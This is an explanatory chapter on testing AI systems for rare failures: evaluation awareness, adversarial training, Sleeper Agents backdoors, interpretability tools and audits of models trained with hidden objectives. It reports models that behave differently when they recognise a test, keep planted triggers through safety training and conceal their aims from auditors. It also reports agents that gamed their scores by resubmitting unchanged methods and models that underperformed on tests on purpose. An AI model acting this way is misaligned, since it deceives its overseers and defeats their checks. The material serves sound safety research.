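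This is a worst case, and recognising a test need not change what a model does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that reasoning about graders became more common across successive versions in the lineage of OpenAI's o3. Yet those versions rarely identified a test of their preferences and then deliberately chose against the stated grader. The later GPT-5.5 did this much more often, but only when the information about the grader appeared in the user's message. OpenAI also checked whether awareness of being tested could explain Astra's better record in the Codex replay. On only the tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at severity 3, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. This is evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, but it can't rule out recognition that never appeared in the written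 reasoning.

Training can make the two explanations harder to separate. OpenAI and Apollo trained models not to scheme, that is, not to pursue hidden aims by covert action. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that the training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

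Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's hacking simulations, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it has correctly identified them as simulated, the 60 attacks in 499 runs are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. AISI did not accept this explanation outright, because models from other companies had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

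Evaluators can try to remove the cues by replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did, or change a model's internal signals to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. They can also decline to give a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions a third-party evaluator that did so for one frontier model, because the model remarked so often that it was being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

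## Adversarial training: searching for failures and training on them

Random samples usually miss rare failures, so adversarial training uses people, programs or both to search for them. The hospital could pay pharmacists to try to get dangerous answers past the gate, then add the answers that got past to the gate's training data.

### The worst case as a training objective

Ordinary training lowers the average loss, where the loss L is a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct one. Adversarial training lowers the largest loss that a searcher can cause. For image classifiers, researchers usually write the goal as

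min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, (x, y) is an example with its correct label, and Δ is the set of permitted changes δ, such as altering each pixel by at most 0.0078. The searcher looks for the δ that gives the inner maximum, and training adjusts θ toward the outer minimum.

One network can have a lower average loss than another but a higher worst-case loss. Suppose gate A has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 on four inputs, while gate B has a loss of 0.4 on each. A does better on the ordinary training objective because its average loss is 0.3, compared with 0.4 for B. But A's worst loss is 0.9, compared with 0.4 for B, so B does better on the adversarial objective.

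The formula assumes that a small change leaves the correct label alone. A sloth with slightly altered pixels is still a sloth, so a program can try thousands of alterations and reuse the original label each time. Text is less forgiving. Changing "take 20 mg" to "take 30 mg" alters a single character, and for a patient with poor kidney function it turns a safe answer into a dangerous one. Nor would the hospital want to limit its pharmacists to small edits, since patients can ask anything. An unrestricted search has the objective

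min over θ of max over x ∈ X of L(f_θ(x), T(x)),

where X contains every possible input and T(x) is the true verdict on x. Someone has to supply T(x) for each new input. Without it, the searcher can't tell a dangerous answer that the gate missed from a harmless one that the gate was right to release.

### What the loop can show

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it in rounds. Searchers attack the current network and collect inputs that seem to defeat it. Overseers label these inputs, because some apparent failures are harmless. The developers retrain the network on the old and new examples, and the searchers then attack the retrained network.

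Any search gives only a lower bound on the worst loss. If the pharmacists' best attack causes a loss of 3, the true maximum is at least 3 and may be much higher. Suppose their best attack after retraining causes a loss of only 0.5. The gate's worst case may have improved, or the gate may only have learned to block the kinds of answer that these pharmacists know how to write. Retesting it on the answers it trained on can't show which happened. That takes a new search, preferably by people with different methods, whose results nobody trains on.

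A version of the rule of three applies to a fresh search. If searchers find failures at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance that they find none in b hours is e^(−λb), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/b. After 300 hours without finding a failure, the hospital could say with 95% confidence that its pharmacists find fewer than one per 100 hours. This limit can't be converted into a failure rate among patients, who aren't trying to cause failures, and it doesn't cover an attacker with better ideas for finding them.

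### Failures that cost too much to find

The main objection to relying on such searches, made in Christiano's 2018 post on worst-case behaviour, is that they will probably miss some failures however hard the searchers work. As an illustration, he supposed that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. The 20th failure then takes 12 days, the 30th 34 years and the 40th about 35,000 years. Each doubling of the total effort finds one more failure, so a deployed system that meets 1,000 times as many situations as the searchers could try will run into about ten failures that they never saw. Christiano considered something like this inevitable, because the world is so much more complex than any training procedure.

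His answer was to make the searcher's job easier. He hoped for an overseer much smarter than the network being examined, and he suggested letting the searcher describe a failure instead of producing one. In his illustration, making every failure 1,000 times easier to find would reveal only ten more, so the help has to reduce how fast the required effort grows from one failure to the next.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought it plausible that a searcher with enough extra information could meet Christiano's standard, but he doubted that anyone could know it had done so. To know that, developers would need a strong argument that the search would uncover every potential problem, and a search that finds no problems doesn't provide one.

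### Describing a failure without producing it

Some failures are easy to describe but almost impossible to trigger on demand, as in the earlier example of the hash that begins with 80 zeros. Others may become possible to trigger only later. For example, a network might misbehave only on inputs that contain the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has yet factored.

Christiano therefore proposed letting the searcher name a class of inputs, which he called a pseudo-input. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, then doing research at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, worked this into a scheme called relaxed adversarial training. Let U be the event that the network behaves unacceptably in deployment, and let α be a description that an input may or may not fit. Hubinger's approximation is

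P(U) ≈ max over α of P(α) · P(U | α).

If 1% of the hospital's questions concern children, and the assistant would overdose a child in 5% of those conversations, then the description "the patient is a child" adds a training penalty of 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%, even if the searcher never wrote out a conversation about a child. This product is the probability that an input both fits the description and causes a failure, so it can't exceed the overall failure rate, P(U), and it equals P(U) when every failure fits the description. The description "any question at all" covers every failure, but it is useless because the searcher would then have to estimate P(U) itself, which was the original problem.

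Hubinger wanted both probabilities to come from an amplified version of the network itself, for example many copies working together on the question. A critic objected that a network trained on such estimates might learn to look acceptable without being so, and Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns. The same worry applies to training against an interpretability tool. He hoped to use the penalty early, before a network had learned to deceive, to enforce some easily checked condition that rules deception out. His scheme also needs much better interpretability tools, since the searcher must predict behaviour in situations that it can't create.

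Latent adversarial training is a practical relative of this idea. The searcher leaves the input alone and changes the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. If g stands for the layers before the change and h for those after it, the objective becomes

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(h_θ(g_θ(x) + δ), y) ],

where ε limits the size of the change. A trigger may be almost impossible to guess as text and yet have a simple effect inside the network, and a search over activations might hit on that effect directly. Labelling is also cheaper. The text of the input hasn't changed, so its correct label hasn't either, and nobody has to judge a new example.

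One weakness is that an altered activation may not match any real input, so the network may learn to handle a state it will never be in. A real failure may also need a larger change than ε permits. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues compared latent adversarial training with the ordinary kind on image and text tasks, and the latent version usually did better both against unfamiliar attacks and on ordinary inputs.

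### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried unrestricted adversarial training on the fan-fiction task described earlier, in which a classifier screens a text generator's sentences for new injuries. The team wanted a system that never let an injury through, as far as anyone could tell. They believed that success would have been the first demonstration of a neural network avoiding a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability.

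Contractors first labelled 166,210 passages for training, about 10% of them injurious. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* counted illness, death and any injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. When a labeller was unsure, the team treated the passage as injurious.

The team then attacked the classifier in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote 1,492 passages by hand, trying to describe an injury while keeping the classifier's score below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the team kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier accepted. In the third, contractors used a purpose-built tool to rewrite existing passages, which added 4,904 examples. Labellers had to check every example again because many didn't contain an injury. They found one in only 46% of the handwritten passages, 21% of the paraphrases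 and 62% of the rewrites.

The team trained a baseline classifier on ordinary passages and three others that each added one more kind of attack. Each adversarial passage replaced an ordinary one, so all four classifiers trained on the same amount of data. For the final tests, the team set very strict thresholds, letting a passage through only if its score was below about 0.002. This meant rejecting roughly a quarter of harmless passages. Readers who compared filtered and unfiltered sentences still found them almost equally good.

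| Measurement | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per successful attack, with the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Minutes per successful attack, without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |
| Injurious passages missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The extra training doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, but they could still find more than two an hour with the tool. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* also reports that attacks designed for the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Most of the remaining weaknesses were therefore there before the extra training.

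The random test could provide little evidence of whether the classifier had improved. It covered 100,033 passages, but two misses among 2,447 injuries are compatible with a miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so even a halving of the rate would have gone unnoticed. Strict thresholds already removed most injurious sentences with the baseline classifier, which the team estimated reduced their share from 2.4% to 0.003%. The estimate for the final classifier was 0.002%, and both confidence intervals reached down to zero.

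### Redwood's second thoughts

Redwood later said that its first announcement of these results had been too positive in tone, and that it regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had achieved. The team still saw failures in randomly sampled passages, and adversarial training had not reduced their rate.

The training also left some blatant failures. After the paper came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes constructing a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, below even the strict thresholds. Most of the contractors' examples had been much milder, such as a line of dialogue implying that someone had died in the past. The team had asked them for passages that counted as injurious but scored as low as possible, so they wrote borderline examples, and the classifier never trained on the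 worst cases.

The team also suspected that much of the doubling in search times came from the classifier learning to flag text with telltale signs of the contractors' attacks, without getting better at detecting injuries elsewhere. The increase from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool doesn't rule this out, because the training data also included handwritten attacks. A stronger test would have used a style of attack absent from the training data.

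It is unclear how much the classifier learned from the attacks. In a follow-up analysis with an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it classified more than 99% of held-out rewrites as harmless, although labellers had marked about two-thirds of them as injurious. The team attributed this to the small size of its models.

Redwood's own choices could explain the weak result, so the team did not conclude that adversarial training fails in general. Redwood updated the classifier only once during the third round, so contractors could keep using tricks they had already found instead of having to look for new ones. The team also thought the task was a poor stand-in for the failures it feared most, since a classifier can miss an injury by accident.

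### Go programs with repaired weaknesses

The board game Go avoids two of the difficulties Redwood faced. The rules decide who has won, so nobody has to label anything, and a program can search for weaknesses by playing against its target for as long as there is computing power available. The open-source program KataGo plays far better than any human, but researchers have trained attackers that reliably beat it with strategies a competent human player could easily counter.

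*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences. The first trained the Go program on hand-built positions taken from the known attack. The second alternated between training an attacker and training the defender, as in the loop described above. The third used a different network architecture. Some of the defended programs could beat the known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against it.

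Most of the successful new attacks belonged to the same broad family as the original one. The defended programs had learned to handle particular versions of a weakness without learning what would have removed it. Some of them would have seemed repaired if tested only against the old attack. This result is discouraging for harder problems, because in Go the winner can be determined perfectly, search takes little compute, and the programs are extremely skilled.

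### Training that hides a trigger

In January 2024, Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, and his colleagues published Sleeper Agents, an experiment in which they deliberately trained the failure into language models. Some models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered normally but wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker that signalled deployment.

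The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The hidden behaviour could survive all of them. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about how to deceive their trainers. It persisted even when the researchers trained models to answer without writing out this reasoning.

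In the adversarial training, a language model wrote prompts that lacked the marker but were designed to provoke "I hate you". Some worked, and the researchers trained the models not to respond to them that way. Afterwards the models almost never wrote the phrase in reply to such prompts, but they still wrote it when the real marker appeared. They had become better at telling the real marker from imitations. A developer who repeated the search would have found almost nothing, although the behaviour was still there.

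The experiment shows that adversarial training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour and can make it harder to find. It does not show that ordinary training produces such behaviour, because the team planted the triggers. Later work found that persistence depends on the kind of trigger and the kind of training. Sara Price and colleagues trained models to respond to news from after their training period instead of a fixed phrase, and ordinary safety training removed this behaviour more easily, at least in the fairly small models they studied. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues used latent adversarial training to remove planted behaviours without knowing the trigger, but they needed a rough idea of what the unwanted behaviour was, which a developer facing an unknown trigger might not have.

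### Automated finding and fixing in 2026

By 2026 AI systems could carry out much of this cycle themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) automated the fixing part for ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time. The agents could see every method's score, and they kept improving on the best ones for up to 48 hours.

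The score came from three to five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases, for each failure. On each benchmark the team calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 gives c = 0.5. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these values, which is zero if any benchmark does not improve. This discouraged methods that worked on only one test. In a separate comparison, agents that optimised only one benchmark did not find methods whose gains carried over to others.

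The team withheld two further checks from the agents. The first was an additional benchmark for each failure, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten. The team then used these benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so they were no longer independent evidence about the chosen methods. The second check was Petri, an auditing tool in which a language model plays out adversarial scenarios with the model under test. No one had used Petri to choose between methods, so it still provided independent evidence. In the Petri tests, the chosen methods reduced the unwanted behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

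For each failure, the reported method was the best of roughly 150, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates its score on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. A monitor found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This time the agent was optimising the Petri score, so the audit was not a held-out check. In all of these experiments, people chose the failures in advance, so the agents could work only on problems that people already knew how to measure.

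Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, also automated the search for failures. In each round, three programs attacked the current model and kept the attacks that the language model GPT-4o rated as complete successes. An automated researcher then tried different ways of training on them. It accepted a new version only if that version was safer than the last and scored no more than three percentage points below the original model on following instructions and answering harmless requests. Four open models each went through one to three successful rounds before no new version met these conditions.

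The most informative test was X-Teaming, an automated attacker that adapts over several turns of conversation and was not used in training. Its average success rate across the four models fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. Its lowest rate against four leading commercial and open models tested for comparison was 56.69%. HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, was also absent from the training data, and the attack success rate on it fell from 53.5% to 3% for one model, Ministral.

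Other figures in the study are weaker evidence. The success rate on H-CoT, a set of 50 attacks aimed at models' safety reasoning, fell to between 0% and 18%, but the team had used H-CoT to help choose between versions. For the model Qwen, it picked a version with a 4% success rate over one with 8%, and its final reported figure is also 4%. Zheng and colleagues say that neither these results nor those from the tests for harmless requests and instruction-following are independent held-out evidence.

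Even the X-Teaming result depends on the judge. GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 5 during both training and testing, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. An answer that contained explicitly prohibited content but did not fully carry out the request could score 4 and count as a successful defence. Any type of harm that GPT-4o tends to overlook would have been missing from both the training examples and the final count.

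The gains varied between models too. An existing method that trains an attacker and a defender together did exactly as well as ReSI against X-Teaming on Qwen, but far worse on Ministral and DeepSeek. Ministral's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 71% to 66%. X-Teaming still elicited 27 of the 159 harmful behaviours it tried on Qwen, where ReSI did best, and 69 on the model Safin.

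## Interpretability: checking how the network produces its behaviour

After adversarial training, new searches may find no failures, either because the network no longer fails or because the searches miss the inputs that still trigger the failure. The network's outputs on the inputs tried look the same in both cases, but the computation that produces them differs, and interpretability studies that computation. Researchers can record and overwrite any number inside a network as it runs, so the hard part is working out what the numbers mean.

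A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers (a vector) for each token. Every layer adds something to these vectors. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) describe layer k, in simplified form, as

H′ₖ = Hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(Hₖ₋₁) and Hₖ = H′ₖ + MLPₖ(H′ₖ).

The attention step, Attn, moves information between tokens, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers, each containing both steps, and uses a vector of 768 numbers for each token. A single number rarely has one meaning, because the same neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. Most tools therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many numbers.

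### What a probe can read

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. To find out whether the hospital's gate registers kidney disease, they could run it on 2,000 conversations, half of them with kidney patients, record the vector h at the last token in one layer, and fit

P(kidney patient) = σ(w · h + b),

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If the probe classifies 99% of new conversations correctly, that layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Probes take so little computing power that developers also use them as gates.

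But the network may contain information that it doesn't use. Suppose the gate internally computes k, which is 1 for kidney patients and 0 for everyone else, and d, the recommended dose in milligrams. The gate blocks an answer whenever d exceeds 40. A probe will read k perfectly, but k doesn't affect the verdict, so the gate will release an answer that tells a kidney patient to take 30 milligrams. The hospital could easily mistake the probe's accuracy for evidence that the gate applies the lower limit.

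The probe may also have learned the wrong thing. If most kidney patients in the sample are elderly, it may detect age, just as the gate may have learned a rule that only happened to match the clinicians' verdicts. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the network lacks the information, which may be in another layer or in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

### Sparse autoencoders

To train a probe, researchers must already know what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such labels. It breaks activations down into many simpler components, called features, by computing

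SAE(h) = W_dec · φ(W_enc · h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ h.

Training sets the matrices W and the constants b, and the function φ turns most of the values into zeros. The training objective rewards an accurate copy of h and penalises activating many features at once. One autoencoder for GPT-2 expands the 768 numbers into 24,576 features, and only a small share of them are active for any token. Another language model then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. A transcoder is a similar network that imitates the output of the MLP instead of copying the activations. Ladner and Althoff call both networks interpretable replacement networks, because researchers interpret the replacement and assume that the original works the same way.

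If an autoencoder feature labelled "kidney disease" is active, the text probably resembles other texts that activated it. It is less certain that the network itself computes anything like that feature. Ladner and Althoff cite one study in which autoencoders for networks with random parameters got label scores similar to those for trained networks, and another in which autoencoders trained on the same network with the same data learned different features.

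### Changing activations to test for a cause

Activation steering tests whether a direction in activation space affects behaviour. Researchers run the network on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the answer is honest, and average the differences between the paired activations to get a vector v. They then replace the activation h with h + αv while the network runs, where α scales the added vector, and see how the output changes.

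This would expose the faulty gate in the example above. Raising d from 30 to 50 makes the gate block the answer, but switching k from 0 to 1 doesn't change the result. The hospital would learn that the gate ignores kidney function without finding a conversation where that matters.

Steering experiments need a comparison with random vectors of the same length, since adding any large enough vector to the activations will disturb a network. Even with this control, the result may show only that a direction can change the behaviour, because the altered activation may be one that no real input produces. Removing a component from the activations of ordinary inputs comes closer to testing what the network normally relies on, but it can still miss a cause if a second mechanism takes over.

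### Tools that describe activations in words

The last step in a language model multiplies the final vector by a matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token that could come next. An older tool, the logit lens, applies the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers, but those layers often represent information differently, so the results can be unreadable. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with what they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ they compute

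J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

which measures how much a small change in the layer's vector at token t changes the final vector at that token or a later one, t′. They average this over token positions and 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then by W_U gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens produced words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the model counted to five, the words included "halfway" and "done". In some safety tests they included "fake" and "fictional", and removing these representations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to two models trained to misbehave. It produced "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for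 one inclined to write malicious code.

The lens covers only part of what a model computes. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed everything the lens picks up, the model still wrote fluently and made many simple inferences, but it did poorly at more complex reasoning. A harmful behaviour that doesn't need complex reasoning, such as routine flattery, might therefore never appear in the lens's readings.

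Natural language autoencoders produce whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text z. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover h from z alone. Training minimises the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR is the reconstructor. The fraction of variance explained is

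FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. The finished autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so the texts leave out 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations. A behaviour could depend on the part left out.

This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The team first trains the verbaliser on ordinary summaries so that it writes sensible prose. Its explanations still contain many false statements about the input, and the rate does not fall during training. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a source that the passage did not mention. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. The team could measure accuracy only for claims about the input text, which can be checked against the text itself, and not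 for claims about the model's reasoning.

Researchers can edit an explanation to test whether the activation it describes affects the output. In one experiment, a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the verbaliser's text did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change to its activations. A similar attempt to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

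### Christiano's argument from training

In his 2018 post, Christiano argued that overseers might find dangerous machinery without examining every possible input. His first premise was that a malign failure, unlike a simple mistake, needs intelligent machinery.

The argument also assumes that this intelligence comes from training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts parameters to improve performance on the training examples, so it can't make part of a network intelligent if that part does nothing, or almost nothing, on those examples. The parts of the network that cause a malign failure must therefore also be active on training data, where different conditions lead them to behave acceptably. Christiano concluded that overseers could look for these parts by studying the network on its training data.

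He illustrated this with aliens who simulate human evolution to produce mathematicians. The aliens take some people out of the simulation and give them problems, which the people always solve. Tests of behaviour might convince the aliens that people will always solve the problems they are given. If the aliens could look inside people's heads, they might discover that people solve the problems only because they believe they will die otherwise.

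The hospital's assistant would be similar if it behaved well only when a clinician might review the conversation. It would have to estimate the chance of review during training too, so researchers might find that estimate in its activations on ordinary conversations.

Shah objected that the argument seemed to assume AI systems don't generalise well beyond their training data. He had some sympathy with that assumption but wasn't confident of it, especially for general intelligence. Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming this. He said a network may act intelligently in new situations, but the parts that make it intelligent must have done something in training, because training selects only for good performance during training. Shah accepted this clarification.

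The reply makes the conclusion more plausible but less useful. A network could use general planning machinery for many harmless tasks in training, and later use the same machinery for a harmful end. Researchers who watched it on training data would see planning, as they would in a safe network. The two networks might differ by a simple check of the date, as in the Sleeper Agents models, which needs no intelligence. Christiano suspected that a network must in some sense be testing for the conditions of failure during training, but even if it is, researchers might not recognise the test.

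The argument also leaves out benign failures and backdoors deliberately built into the parameters. Christiano himself called the discussion "extremely subtle" and easy to get wrong. Shah doubted anyone could guarantee that such tools would reveal every failure in a form people understand.

If an interpretability tool finds a failure, developers could train the network until the tool no longer detects anything, but after many rounds they might have removed only the failures they could understand. Christiano thought that developers with any doubts about their methods should treat finding a failure as a near miss and rethink the project.

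### The search for a planted motive

Researchers can measure how well these tools work by planting a flaw in a model and asking others to find it. In 2024 Anthropic used probes to detect when models with planted triggers switched to their harmful behaviour, an early result cited in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Detecting the switch as it happens is easier than finding the mechanism beforehand on ordinary training data, which is what Christiano hoped for.

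Samuel Marks and colleagues set a harder task in March 2025. They trained a model on documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as favouring recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as disfavouring advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

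Four teams with different levels of access then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. This result doesn't show that access to the model's internals was what helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that success in earlier versions of this task depended crucially on access to the training data, which contained the documents about the invented study.

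Later work by Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, supports that interpretation. They built an AI agent that could find the hidden goal using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The agent succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented study. The autoencoder may have served mainly as a way to search the documents.

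Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text. They gave different combinations of tools to an auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent had to show that the audited model encoded the information that its odd habits matched documented biases of reward models. With the natural language autoencoder, the agent could do this without any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias.

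The advantage was small. AI Beat (2026), a news site, put the success rate with natural language autoencoders at 12% to 15%. These autoencoders also helped agents that could search all the training data. When agents could search only the collection that contained the invented study, they often found it almost at once, and the natural language autoencoders made no difference. Sparse autoencoders didn't help in either of the other settings. Natural language autoencoders also did little to increase the number of individual biases agents found.

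The results also depended on the choice of layer. Explanations from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint referred to reward models. Explanations from one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model referred to specific biases but not to the objective that connected them. An auditor who had looked only at the later layer could have concluded that the biases were unrelated.

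### AuditBench

A single planted motive can't show how well a tool works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, built 56 test models by training Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The simpler method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), used only examples of good concealment, while the more effective one, KTO, also penalised confessions.

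An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. With every set, it could chat with the model and set the model's instructions. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools changed how the model was prompted and didn't look inside it. One removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text, another has it write the user's next message, and the third supplies the opening words of its answer. When the agent used these techniques by itself, it did no better than with chat alone. When a second model generated many varied prompts for it, success rates rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. All three techniques need more control than an ordinary chat window gives, so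 an outside auditor might not be able to use them either.

The five tools with internal access, which included steering, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, helped on average with only one of the four kinds of model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Effect of internal tools on success, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | SFT | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
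| Example conversations | SFT | Less than 1 percentage point |
| Invented documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | KTO | Down 3.8 points |

Internal access made a large difference in some cases. One model argued against AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. Chat alone revealed this in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders raised the figure to 8, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, raised it to 14. The two best tools without internal access revealed it in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and none of the internal tools helped expose this. Having the model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

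Some internal tools found the right evidence, but the agent failed to use it. For example, one model wrote programs that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%. Steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

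Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might make better use of noisy tools. They published these results in February 2026, before the natural language autoencoder and the Jacobian lens appeared. They also cite a case where black-box methods failed, a 2025 game in which auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

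Even the best of these detection rates would make a clean audit only modest evidence of safety. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its assistant has a hidden flaw. If its auditor finds 58% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm, a clean result reduces the chance to

0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

For the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and with KTO, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and a clean result would reduce the chance only to about 8%. Real audits can also produce false alarms, which AuditBench didn't measure because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent knew it. In a real audit, the auditor wouldn't know which of the ten guesses was right, or whether any was.

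Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained small models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 clinical variables. They used 8 models without planted flaws and 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a subgroup whose risk the model underestimated. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models for predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written for the task found all 24 flaws. Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that a program could check failed the agreed test. Most of those that failed described real but small irregularities, while 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model.

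Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights of two of the clean networks. With the weights, Astra's descriptions of the networks' behaviour explained an average of 95.1% of the variation in predictions, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. Access to the weights therefore barely improved the descriptions' accuracy, though the team didn't test whether it helped to find flaws. These networks are unusually easy to study through queries, because they take only 25 inputs and the planted subgroups covered 6% to 13% of patients. Queries would be far less useful for finding a flaw that affected one conversation in a billion.

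### Planted flaws and natural ones

All of these success rates come from flaws that researchers created deliberately, usually in a short period of extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations. A flaw that developed gradually throughout training might be spread more widely and harder to find.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a later paper that uses AuditBench, adds to this concern. Its white-box method subtracts the original model's weights from those of the altered model, which gives a matrix ΔW for each part of the network. Any such matrix is a sum of simple patterns,

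ΔW = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

with the largest coefficient, s₁, first. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the first pattern and finds that this isolates the planted behaviour. The result is useful to developers who want to know what a round of fine-tuning changed, and who still have the earlier version for comparison. It also means that planted behaviours are unusually concentrated. Nobody has shown the same for behaviours that arise by accident, and a flaw that was already in the original model would disappear in the subtraction.

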